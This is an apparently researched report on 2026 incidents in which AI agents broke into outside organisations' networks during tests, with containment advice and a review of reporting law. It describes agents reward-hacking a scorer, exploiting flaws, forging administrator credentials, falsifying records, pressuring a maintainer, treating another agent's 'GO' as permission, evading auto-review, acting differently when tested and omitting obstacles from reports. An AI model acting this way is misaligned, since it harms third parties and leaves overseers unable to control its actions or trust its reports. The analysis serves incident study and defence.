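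Google confirmed that its model Gemini had entered three companies' networks in May during one of Irregular's tests. According to a report quoted by Willison (2026), Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Each time, it stopped after determining that the company was real.

Models from four developers broke into other organisations' networks during one tester's exercises, which strongly suggests a fault in the exercises. But the models behaved differently once inside. Opus 4.7 continued attacking a target it had identified as real, while Gemini and Anthropic's research model withdrew. The tasks and the evidence that a target was real varied from run to run, so this was not a controlled comparison. Anthropic is right to be cautious about reading a trend into its three models. The models that withdrew had already broken in, so withdrawing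 only limited the damage.

### The UK institute's test and its replays

The UK's AI Security Institute had a different kind of incident during a test that began on 25 July. It had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. It told the agents which simulated networks they could attack and named several systems they could not, but did not explain what they could do on the open internet. The Institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. It identified 19 events in which agents had gone beyond the scope of the test.

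Two of these events involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the agent reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside services. In the other, it made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet. According to OpenAI, the set-up did not work and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server. Both were unsanctioned uses of real services, but neither was a break-in on the scale of the one at Hugging Face.

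The other developer was Anthropic, whose Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The Institute reported that no harm resulted.

In October the Institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, for which it replayed the scenario with altered instructions. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the same model often answered that such an attack would be harmful. These results count against the theory that agents attack outsiders only because they mistake them for part of a game. They suggest that a model can correctly say an attack would be harmful and still carry it out when it has a task to finish.

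Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also more often stated that they were being tested. They may have become more careful about other people's systems, or they may behave better when they suspect a test. In its own assessment of the incident, also published in October, Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

### Alleged attacks and heavy use of public websites

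Evidence for some other cases is weaker. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to, or attacked, databases of widely used computer code, public information websites and foreign governments' databases of sensitive health information. The last group may include the Australian government portal where an agent looking into medical spending reached files, but the allegation of access to "sensitive health information" claims more than that. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of these incidents may not have been break-ins, because an agent can escape its limits without entering anyone else's system.

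The allegation about public information websites leaves open whether any agent broke in. An agent has broken in if it used a stolen password or exploited a flaw to read restricted files. Downloading thousands of public pages is not a break-in, although it may slow the website down and cost its owner money. Server logs can show heavy traffic without showing which of these happened. They also may not show whose agent was responsible, especially if the agent routed its traffic through somebody else's account, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

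| Case | What is known | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Confirmed intrusion | Both companies' investigations, and METR's study of the agents' records |
| Claude in Irregular's tests | Confirmed intrusions at three organisations | Anthropic's review |
| OpenAI's model in Irregular's test | Confirmed intrusion into one website | OpenAI, citing Irregular |
| Meta's model in Irregular's test | Confirmed exploitation of a third party's service; the model's name and the alterations are attributed | Meta's statement; unnamed sources |
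| Gemini in Irregular's test | Confirmed intrusions at three companies | Google's confirmation |
| UK institute's test | Confirmed misuse of outside services and an attempted attack on a software project | The Institute's investigation |
| Code databases, information websites and foreign health data | Alleged access or attacks; the extent is disputed or unclear | California Attorney General |

The first six rows are based largely on accounts from the companies and testers themselves, who have an interest in making their mistakes look understandable but also hold the only complete records. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had detected Claude's activity, and the victims in the Indian cases that CERT-In announced had noticed nothing either. The number of known intrusions therefore depends partly on which developers have searched their records.

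### Why the agents did it

At Hugging Face, the agents were trying to cheat on their test. AI researchers call this reward hacking, a form of specification gaming aimed at a high score. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

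Many of the 198 were probably impossible, but not necessarily all. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken in the intended way. An agent with a solvable task could also finish and leave before it found the board, but time alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to reason, and it had let some of them reason for far longer than its customers can pay for.

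Investigators disagree somewhat about what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI's first account and Hugging Face's reconstruction describe an attempt to steal the solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had their flags, having worked out within hours how ExploitGym generates them. But they had read in the test's published description that a scorer would check whether they had got the flag by the intended route, so they looked for a way to fool it. The scorer in OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so these agents could have submitted the flags they already had, and the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

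METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. METR found errors in that work and could not rule out deception. About 7% of the agents had also falsified parts of their records, apparently in small trials aimed at the scorer. METR's account of the agents' motives is still convincing, because it rests on what large numbers of them wrote at the time, and OpenAI's August summary also says that worries about the scorer kept many of them going.

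Training had encouraged this sort of behaviour. OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run that had helped produce the research model and found that agents increasingly probed the systems around them as training went on. For example, one agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it read the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar conduct more likely. Another had to set a particular time for a post on a simulated social media site, but the site offered no way to do this, so the agent took control of the underlying machine and changed the time there. In such cases, OpenAI's training rewarded the result without penalising the method.

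The agents also influenced each other. In its reasoning, one agent considered running code on Hugging Face's servers but wrote "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a deadline of six minutes, and the first agent treated this as permission and went ahead. Neither agent had authority to approve an attack. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents on shared tasks, and believes this habit carried over to settings where cooperation was forbidden.

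A small minority of agents refused. One wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical" and that it would not take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and found that more than 90% quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly. Those who joined commonly acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. They joined because the results might help everybody on the board, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

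### Bad conduct or bad containment?

Anthropic considers its own three cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model, and alignment is the model's tendency to act as its developer intends. Anthropic's view is mostly fair for these cases, because Claude was instructed to attack, was falsely assured that nothing real was within reach, and had an open connection. But a false belief does not fully excuse Opus 4.7, which had recognised in its reasoning that a company was real, or Mythos 5, which registered an e-mail account and tried to obtain money for a phone number so that it could publish its package. Anthropic concedes that going to these lengths fell short of the behaviour it wants.

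The agents that attacked Hugging Face had less excuse. They had been told to use one particular weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. Nobody had told them to attack an outside company, and many recognised that they did not have permission. OpenAI calls this misaligned behaviour but attributes it to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents.

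California argues that the attack was foreseeable once OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) supports part of that argument. The attack needed at least three previously unknown flaws, but earlier hacking tests and expert assessments had suggested that leading models could manage this. Whether OpenAI should have expected its models to choose to attack is a separate question, but the events of May and June gave it good reason to expect this.

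OpenAI might have prevented the breach by fixing only one problem. Without a route to the internet, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face, however badly they behaved. Monitoring alone might also have been enough, since OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But an alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and the on-call staff had let the run of 27 June continue.

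Better behaviour by the models would also have prevented the attack, and their behaviour could be changed. OpenAI later built a test of how readily its models attack systems outside their task. In early experiments, giving the models the instructions and surrounding software that customers get could cut the rate of such attacks more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had deliberately left this measure out. But even if a hundredfold fall had applied directly to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, seven would have remained, and a single agent had found the credentials that made the attack possible.

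The two causes were also connected, because a lapse in containment helped produce the behaviour that later defeated the containment measures. Nobody closed the message board in May, so agents could use the board during the research model's training, and training rewarded some of them for similar workarounds. On the evidence so far, ordinary lapses best explain how agents reached outsiders in Irregular's tests, while the attack on Hugging Face required both serious lapses and models that would exploit them.

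A developer can seal off a hacking test, and after July OpenAI paused some of its training while it tried to do this properly. But an agent that collects prices or researches medical spending needs the open internet to do its job. It can reach other people's systems even when everything is configured correctly, so preventing unauthorised access depends much more than in a test on what the agent does when it reaches a login page.

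## How can an operator keep an agent within authorised limits?

Before an agent gets to a login page, its operator can choose which sites it can visit, which passwords it can use and which steps need a person's approval. The operator can enforce these choices with software the agent cannot change. Limits written into the agent's instructions also help, but tests from 2026 show that current models still sometimes ignore them.

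### Limiting the network

The strictest measure is to give the agent no outside connection. An agent that checks invoices or repairs a program can often work entirely on files the operator supplies. If it needs something else, a person or a separate program can fetch it. Keirstead, an outside expert quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack*, argues that OpenAI's test agents should have had to request software packages from people or other agents outside the sandbox, who would put the packages in a read-only location. Keirstead also questions why the sandbox was not behind a data diode, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction.

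If a task needs a few outside services, the operator can list the permitted destinations and block the rest. But a permitted service may connect to other places. OpenAI's agents escaped in July through a package store on such a list. GitLab (2026), which makes tools for software developers, warns that any system that runs code behind such a list has the same weakness, including the machines that ordinary companies use to build and test their software automatically. Before adding a service, the operator should find out what it can fetch. For example, a translation site that opens any web page on request gives the agent access to most of the web.

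### Passwords, scope and approval

An agent's credentials should work for only one job and expire soon after it. For example, an agent that has to read one database for an hour should get a token that can only read that database and expires after an hour. If someone hijacks the agent, or the agent oversteps, the token is of little use elsewhere. By contrast, on 9 July OpenAI's newly rebuilt package store issued tokens valid for a year, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Short lifetimes do not help if the agent gets hold of the key that creates the tokens, so the operator has to keep that key on a system the agent cannot reach. Agents took such a key on 13 July and could then make themselves administrators at any time.

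These limits cover only the credentials that the operator issues. To stop an agent from using passwords it finds, the operator needs a browser or other tool that blocks any password from outside the operator's own store.

Both the agent and its tools should receive the scope in writing, as a list of permitted sites, data and actions. The tools need the list to enforce the limits, and the agent needs it because otherwise it will keep running into unexplained barriers and may look for ways round them. The scope may also need revising during a long task. Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer quoted in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), criticises OpenAI for judging the risk only at the start of a test. He recommends that operators reconsider an agent's tools, and whether the task should continue, each time the agent gains a new ability.

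Some steps should wait for a person's approval, especially those that are hard to undo or that affect outsiders, such as logging in, buying, deleting or publishing something. The approval has to arrive through a channel that no agent can write to. Otherwise an agent may mistake another agent's message for permission, as one of OpenAI's agents did in July when another sent it a "GO". People who receive dozens of requests a day tend to approve them without reading. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, therefore offers "auto-review", in which a second model checks commands that need extra permission and blocks risky ones or asks the user. In preliminary experiments on records of the July attack, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Even with an employee's approval, an agent is not authorised to enter another company's system.

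### Recording, stopping and giving up

Rate limits cap how many requests an agent sends, how much it spends or how many copies of it run at once. They protect websites from overload and limit the damage from a fault, but an agent with a stolen password can break in with a single request.

A useful log records which agent took each action, which credential it used, who assigned the task and who approved the action. This requires a separate identity for every agent. Many of OpenAI's agents used the package store with the same credentials, so it was hard to tell them apart in the store's own records. OpenAI stopped giving them those credentials when it rebuilt the store in early July.

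Stopping an agent involves more than ending its program. On 20 July OpenAI's staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disable 311 areas of the package store that agents had used for messages. By 23 July they had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still in use. An operator should rehearse a full stop, including cancelling credentials and checking that nothing has restarted. It should also decide beforehand who can order a stop and when, since OpenAI's on-call staff let the June run continue despite an alert.

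Agents also need an acceptable way to fail. A deployer can provide one by accepting "not available" as an answer and telling the agent whom to ask. Developers can also train agents to fail acceptably. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders (programs that score a model's work during training) that reward recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

### The price list again

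The kitchen firm's agent found a contractor's password in a public code repository, logged in to a wholesaler's website and copied its price list. The table applies each measure separately to that case.

| Measure | What would have happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No connection; a simple program saves the public price pages for the agent | The agent could open neither the repository nor the login page | Stopped |
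| List of permitted sites, without the repository | The agent would not have found the password | Stopped |
| Short-lived credentials from the firm | The agent used somebody else's password | No effect |
| Browser that submits only the firm's own passwords | The login would have failed | Stopped |
| Written scope, given only to the agent | The agent might have obeyed it | Uncertain |
| Approval before every login | The employee would have seen an unfamiliar username | Stopped, if the employee read the request |
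| Rate limit | One login and a few pages are within any sensible limit | No effect |
| Log of every action | The firm could have traced the login to the agent and the employee | Recorded |
| Tested way to stop every run | The agent would have finished before anybody had a reason to use it | No effect on the first login |
| "Not publicly listed" accepted as an answer | The agent would have had less reason to keep looking | Less likely |

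The list of permitted sites suits this job because the employee already knows which rivals and suppliers to check. It would not work if the employee wanted the agent to discover new suppliers. The password rule would still apply then, and it blocks the harmful step directly. But if the contractor had published a web link containing an access token, the agent could have opened the price list without submitting a password. The firm should use both measures, since neither is expensive and each covers cases that the other misses.

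A log could also have helped somebody respond quickly if the firm had set an alert for logins. The wholesaler could have made the contractor's password expire after a week, which would probably have made it useless by the time the agent found it.

### How an agent can identify itself

Website owners often cannot tell whether a visitor is a person or an agent, let alone whose agent it is. Browsers and other programs send a short label with their name, but a program can send a false name. A site can also compare the visitor's network address with a list that the agent's operator publishes, though addresses change and several customers may share one.

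A digital signature is harder to fake. The operator keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key on its website. Software around the agent uses the private key to sign details of each request, such as its destination and the time, and the receiving site checks the signature with the public key. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, published a general method for signing web requests in 2024. In 2025 it set up a working group called Web Bot Auth to adapt the method for automated visitors.

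With signatures, a site can let known agents read its public pages, keep them away from its login page and contact the operator if something goes wrong. This goes further than robots.txt, a file that can only ask automated visitors to avoid certain pages. But a signature identifies only the holder of the key, and a hijacked agent's requests still carry a valid signature. Ordinary browsers do not sign their requests, so an agent without a signature can still pass for a person.

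A site may also need to know who an agent is acting for and what that person has allowed. Many services already do this with OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. In February 2026 NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on how companies could apply existing identity standards, including OAuth, to AI agents. NIST also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative that month. NIST's standards are generally voluntary for private companies.

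If the agent in the price list case had used a signature, the wholesaler could have checked it to find out whose agent was using the contractor's account. If the wholesaler's site had admitted agents only with a token issued to them, it would have refused the login, because the wholesaler had never issued one to the kitchen firm.

### What companies changed after July

OpenAI has removed the package store from the research environment where the July attack began. Its technical report says that high-risk work may no longer have any direct or indirect internet connection, except to a service that supplies stored copies of web material for specific tasks. Code from models must run inside virtual machines, which imitate separate computers and restrict access to the real computer they run on. Two independent sets of network controls surround these virtual machines, and OpenAI is adding measures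 to stop a compromised program from changing its own network limits. The company is also developing tools that use its models to look for gaps.

OpenAI now monitors the reasoning and actions of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in tests. When the monitoring system raises one of the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on automatic shutdown for cases where nobody responds.

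These changes were tested on 20 September, when an agent in training that should have had no internet access reached a public chatbot through a gap involving DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. An alert went off after 15 minutes, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Detection was much faster than in the summer, when agents used their message board for weeks, but the stop was still slow, given that an agent needs only minutes to log in and copy a price list. OpenAI then halted training, tests and tool use with its most capable models until it had taken further precautions.

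Other companies are selling tools for containing agents. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* mentions two new ones from Nvidia, OpenShell and Sentry, but notes that OpenAI would still have to fix how its models behave inside such limits.

### How often models stay within scope

Developers have begun to measure this behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July attack. OpenAI ran the tests of blocked actions, warnings and planted targets without its production safeguards, and let the models reason for as long as possible.

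| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round auto-review after it blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for another way past a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside the assigned hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
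| The same office work, with written rules on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The test of warnings and access barriers is closest to the kitchen firm's situation. In simulated professional work, each trial began just after the model had met a barrier, such as an "access denied" message. Astra looked for a way round it in almost a fifth of the trials. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and extra safeguards might well have stopped many of the attempts. Even so, a firm should not rely on the model alone to stop at a login page.

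In the office tests, written rules specified when the agent had to pause for approval, for example before some purchases and messages. The rules cut Sol's overall rate of unintended outcomes by more than half and its rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's overall rate was already much lower, and the rules reduced it only slightly. Its rate of leaking data was essentially unchanged (4.3% without the rules and 4.5% with them). At a rate of 3.0%, a thousand equally difficult tasks would produce about 30 unintended outcomes. OpenAI made these tasks deliberately confusing, so the rate should be lower in ordinary office work.

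Astra's score of zero on the planted targets is harder to interpret. OpenAI chose extremely difficult hacking tasks and hid a second flag in the surrounding software, where a model could reach it only by attacking something outside the task. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong forum post, questions this evidence because Astra may have recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI warns that two planted targets in one kind of task provide limited evidence about other situations.

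The UK's AI Security Institute got a very different result when it tested Astra before release. Astra completed a simulated attack on a software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some tests, Astra attacked targets after the Institute had told it that anything not listed was out of scope. It sometimes recognised in its reasoning that a step was out of scope but took it anyway, because the step seemed harmless or nobody had expressly forbidden it.

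Part of the increase may be due to greater skill, since a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts. The Institute also tested without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have known that it was in a simulation. But these results count against treating Astra's zeros as a general property of the model. They also show why a written scope should state that everything not listed is forbidden, and why the tools should enforce that rule.

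### The model that OpenAI withheld

OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the release after internal tests. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision and gave no new date.

The model completed demanding tasks better than GPT-6 Astra but was worse at staying within what users had permitted. It sometimes continued without asking, or used outside tools and services when doing so could be unsafe. It was also less reliable in reporting what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI has not published the failure rates behind that judgement, so outsiders cannot tell how far short the model fell.

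Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and preventing "model laziness", in which it gives up before finishing. An agent is not much use if it stops at every obstacle, but it may do what the kitchen firm's agent did if it never stops. OpenAI lost a product launch because of the decision, which is some evidence that its tests can affect what it releases. It also means that a deployer should repeat its own checks after every update, because a newer model may be more capable and less careful.

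GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports. Such omissions are a problem for anyone who supervises an agent by reading its summaries; the kitchen firm's spreadsheet, for example, contained no sign of the login.

### Useful agents and small firms

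Isolation is demanding even for a test laboratory. *Agent Sandboxing*, by the coding-agent company OpenHands, recommends blocking almost all outgoing traffic and replacing outside services with local imitations. Somebody then has to keep those imitations and the internal store of software packages up to date, which OpenHands concedes is a real burden. OpenAI reports significant costs and delays to its research from its new controls.

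Isolation can also defeat the purpose of a commercial agent. A travel-booking agent is useless if it cannot reach airlines' websites, and it saves little time if it must ask before every click. The operator can make isolation more practical by splitting the job between two agents. One might search the open web without any passwords. The other could make bookings, but it would visit only three airlines' sites and act on the search results only after a person had checked them. This limits the damage from a mistake by either agent, though it takes more work to set up.

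A small firm may have nobody who can configure a firewall or answer an alert at night, so it depends heavily on the settings its supplier chooses. OpenAI by default gives its users' agents the written rules on asking for approval, and it monitors all tool use by customers' Astra agents. A small firm can add inexpensive measures, such as giving the agent its own account with no saved passwords, running it only during working hours and having a named employee read the log.

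The supplier cannot do all of this, because it may not know what its customers have permission to do. A login to a wholesaler's website looks the same whether the kitchen firm is a registered customer or its agent has found somebody else's password. The firm knows whether it has an account, so it has to record this in the agent's settings before work begins.

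## Who must be told after an AI agent breaks in?

None of the main American or European reporting laws expressly requires the operator of an AI agent to tell an organisation that the agent has broken into its systems. Most require the hacked organisation to inform a regulator, the people whose data was exposed, or both. A few require the developer of a powerful model to report to a government, mostly after severe harm.

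This leaves a gap, because the operator may be the only party that knows about the break-in. In the price list case, the wholesaler cannot report a login it has not noticed. The kitchen firm could find the login in its own log, but no breach law requires it to tell the wholesaler.

### What the hacked organisation must report

The table lists the main duties of an organisation that has been broken into. CIRCIA is the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. It binds companies only once a final rule from CISA, the federal cyber security agency, takes effect.

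| Law | Trigger | Recipient and time limit |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The data protection regulator within 72 hours; the people affected "without undue delay" if the risk to them is high |
| NIS2 | An incident with a significant impact on the organisation's services | The national authority: a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, a final report a month after that notice |
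| California's breach law | An intruder has taken, or probably taken, residents' unencrypted personal information | The residents within 30 days; the attorney general within a further 15 days if there are more than 500 of them |
| CIRCIA | A substantial cyber incident at a company in a critical infrastructure sector | CISA within 72 hours, and within 24 hours of any ransom payment |
| US securities rules | An incident at a listed company that matters to investors | The public, within four business days of the company deciding that it matters |

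Every American state has its own breach law, and New York's notification limit is also 30 days. These time limits generally start when the hacked organisation learns of the breach. If an agent copies a clinic's patient list and the clinic doesn't notice, it can't notify the regulator or the patients until somebody tells it, so the operator's silence delays both notices.

NIS2 comes closest to requiring an agent's operator to report a break-in. An incident can count as significant because of the damage it could do to others, and the directive's definition of an incident is not limited to the reporting organisation's own systems. But an organisation has to report an incident only if it affects the organisation's own services. If a developer's agent copied another company's files while the developer's services ran normally, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report.

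California's breach law also requires a business that holds personal information for somebody else to tell the owner immediately if an intruder takes it. That rule fits suppliers such as Mixpanel, which lost OpenAI's customer data, but it would be hard to apply to an operator whose own agent took the data.

### California's definition and the Hugging Face case

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The duty covers only models above the law's computing threshold.

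| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The July attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | An unsupervised cyberattack is a listed risk, but the harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but again with no reported death or injury |
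| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

In July KQED reported that the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack and that it expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The second claim is too broad, because the exception for evaluations appears only in the fourth part of the definition and covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. The evaluation OpenAI was running, ExploitGym, was designed to measure hacking.

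The fourth part is the only one that requires no actual harm. OpenAI's agents forged administrator credentials to get past the company's controls, and some falsified parts of their records. Most of this became public only in August, and it makes KQED's conclusion less certain than it looked in July. The conclusion is probably still right, because the falsified records were apparently aimed at the test's scorer, forging a credential is a normal hacking technique, and a prosecutor would still have to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

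A report under SB 53 would have done little to help the victim. The developer sends it to the state but need not send a copy to the hacked organisation. The organisation cannot get one through a public records request either, because the law exempts these reports. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027 the Office will also publish an annual summary without names.

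New York's RAISE Act copies the four-part definition, so the Hugging Face attack would probably fall outside it too. From 1 January 2027, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* shortens the main deadline to 72 hours. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier, when it learns enough to reasonably believe so. A company therefore cannot gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. California's law uses the word "discovering", which leaves more room for argument about when its 15 days begin.

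### Five days under the European code

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers a wider range of incidents. Providers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, without undue delay. Under the act, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

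The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets deadlines that define "without undue delay" for its signatories. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, and reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and which model was involved. Signatories must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

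OpenAI says it found evidence on 20 July linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack. If the attack was a serious incident, OpenAI's first report was due by 25 July. The exclusion for research models might not have removed this duty, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part and was already available to customers.

It is less clear whether every break-in must be reported. The act's definition does not mention cybersecurity breaches, although the code sets a deadline for reporting serious ones. An agent that stole patients' records could well trigger the duty to report through the rules on fundamental rights, but one that read aggregate statistics and a few configuration files probably would not.

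The code does not require signatories to tell the victim either, though they promise to make it easier for third parties to report incidents to them. The AI Office would learn the victim's name from the report and could warn the victim, but this would take longer than an email from the developer.

Companies may worry that a report will be used against them. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has clarified that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Fear of admitting wrongdoing is therefore not a good reason to delay a report, though a regulator or court could still act on the facts in it.

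### Whom OpenAI told

There are so few duties to notify victims that disclosure has depended largely on the developers. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI contacted the victim on the day it found the connection and told the public a day later. By then Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The National (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

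OpenAI then searched the records of its earlier training and tests for similar behaviour. On 25 September it announced that it had notified dozens of third parties, including governments, universities and public agencies, and was notifying more as it found new cases. After reviewing about 50 petabytes of records, it had notified more than 100. MeriTalk, citing The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal, lists the US departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission among those affected.

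OpenAI has a much lower threshold for notifying organisations than the law does. It notifies an organisation if a model may have bypassed a security control or made a service less available, or if a model's misaligned behaviour had some other bad effect on the organisation's website or service. One example is "agent spam", in which agents post material on public sites, such as by using wiki pages as message boards, and the owners have to clean it up. The total of more than 100 organisations may therefore include some that were not broken into.

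OpenAI generally withholds the names of those it notifies, although they may identify themselves. On 16 September, it announced a separate procedure for informing the public. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, report that the company aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases involving third parties usually go on a slower track with no comparable limit. These deadlines apply to publication, not to private warnings to victims.

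### Australia's complaint

The sharpest criticism came from Australia, where an OpenAI agent researching medical spending had broken into a government portal for Medicare statistics. Documents released in parliament on 23 November show how the warning was passed on. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives this sequence of events, in Australian time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
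| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the intrusion during its review |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI e-mails a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff find the e-mail in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, informs the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline |
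| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the intrusion |

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to give notice and called the way it did so unacceptable. OpenAI said the delay between discovery and notice was due to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Albanese said Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had acknowledged the company's protocols were not good enough.

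The delay of almost three months involved two failures. For about eight weeks, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done, which is a failure of monitoring. It then knew for at least another 29 days without telling the agency. This second period is the better basis for a complaint about notification, and it is nearly six times the five days the European code allows for a serious breach.

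The government lost time too. More than five days passed between OpenAI's e-mail and the closure of the portal. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. An inbox for security tips is a normal place to report a flaw, but a developer whose own agent broke into a government agency could also have telephoned the national cyber security centre.

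The agency rated the incident low-impact, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. No law described above would clearly have required OpenAI to report it to anyone.

### Reasons to wait and reasons to hurry

An operator has some good reasons to check its findings before it notifies anyone. Tracing an action to a particular agent can be hard, especially if many agents share credentials. A mistaken warning wastes the recipient's time, and recipients would soon ignore a developer that sent hundreds of them. Publishing a victim's name before the victim has fixed the flaw could also attract criminals.

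The danger of exposure is a reason to delay publication, but a private message does not create that danger. The Australian documents show that once Services Australia knew of the breach, its head of cyber security planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. The agency wanted time before the public heard, while the Australian government was angry that it had not heard sooner.

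Doubt about whether its agent was responsible gives a company less reason to stay silent than it may seem, because the victim often holds the missing evidence. Hugging Face recognised credentials that OpenAI's staff asked about on 20 July, and its own investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server and the outside storage account that the agents had used. The two companies connected their cases within a day of comparing their findings. If OpenAI had waited until it was certain before making contact, it would have been investigating without Hugging Face's evidence.

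A victim that has not noticed an intrusion cannot protect itself. It needs to cancel stolen passwords, look for hidden accounts or programs that would let an intruder return, and save its logs before its systems overwrite them. The danger can outlast the test, as the keys left behind in OpenAI's own network showed. In Australia, the agent made the server carry out instructions without any account or password. Anyone else who found that flaw could have used it until 15 September, 88 days after the break-in, when the agency closed the portal within about four days of reading the e-mail.

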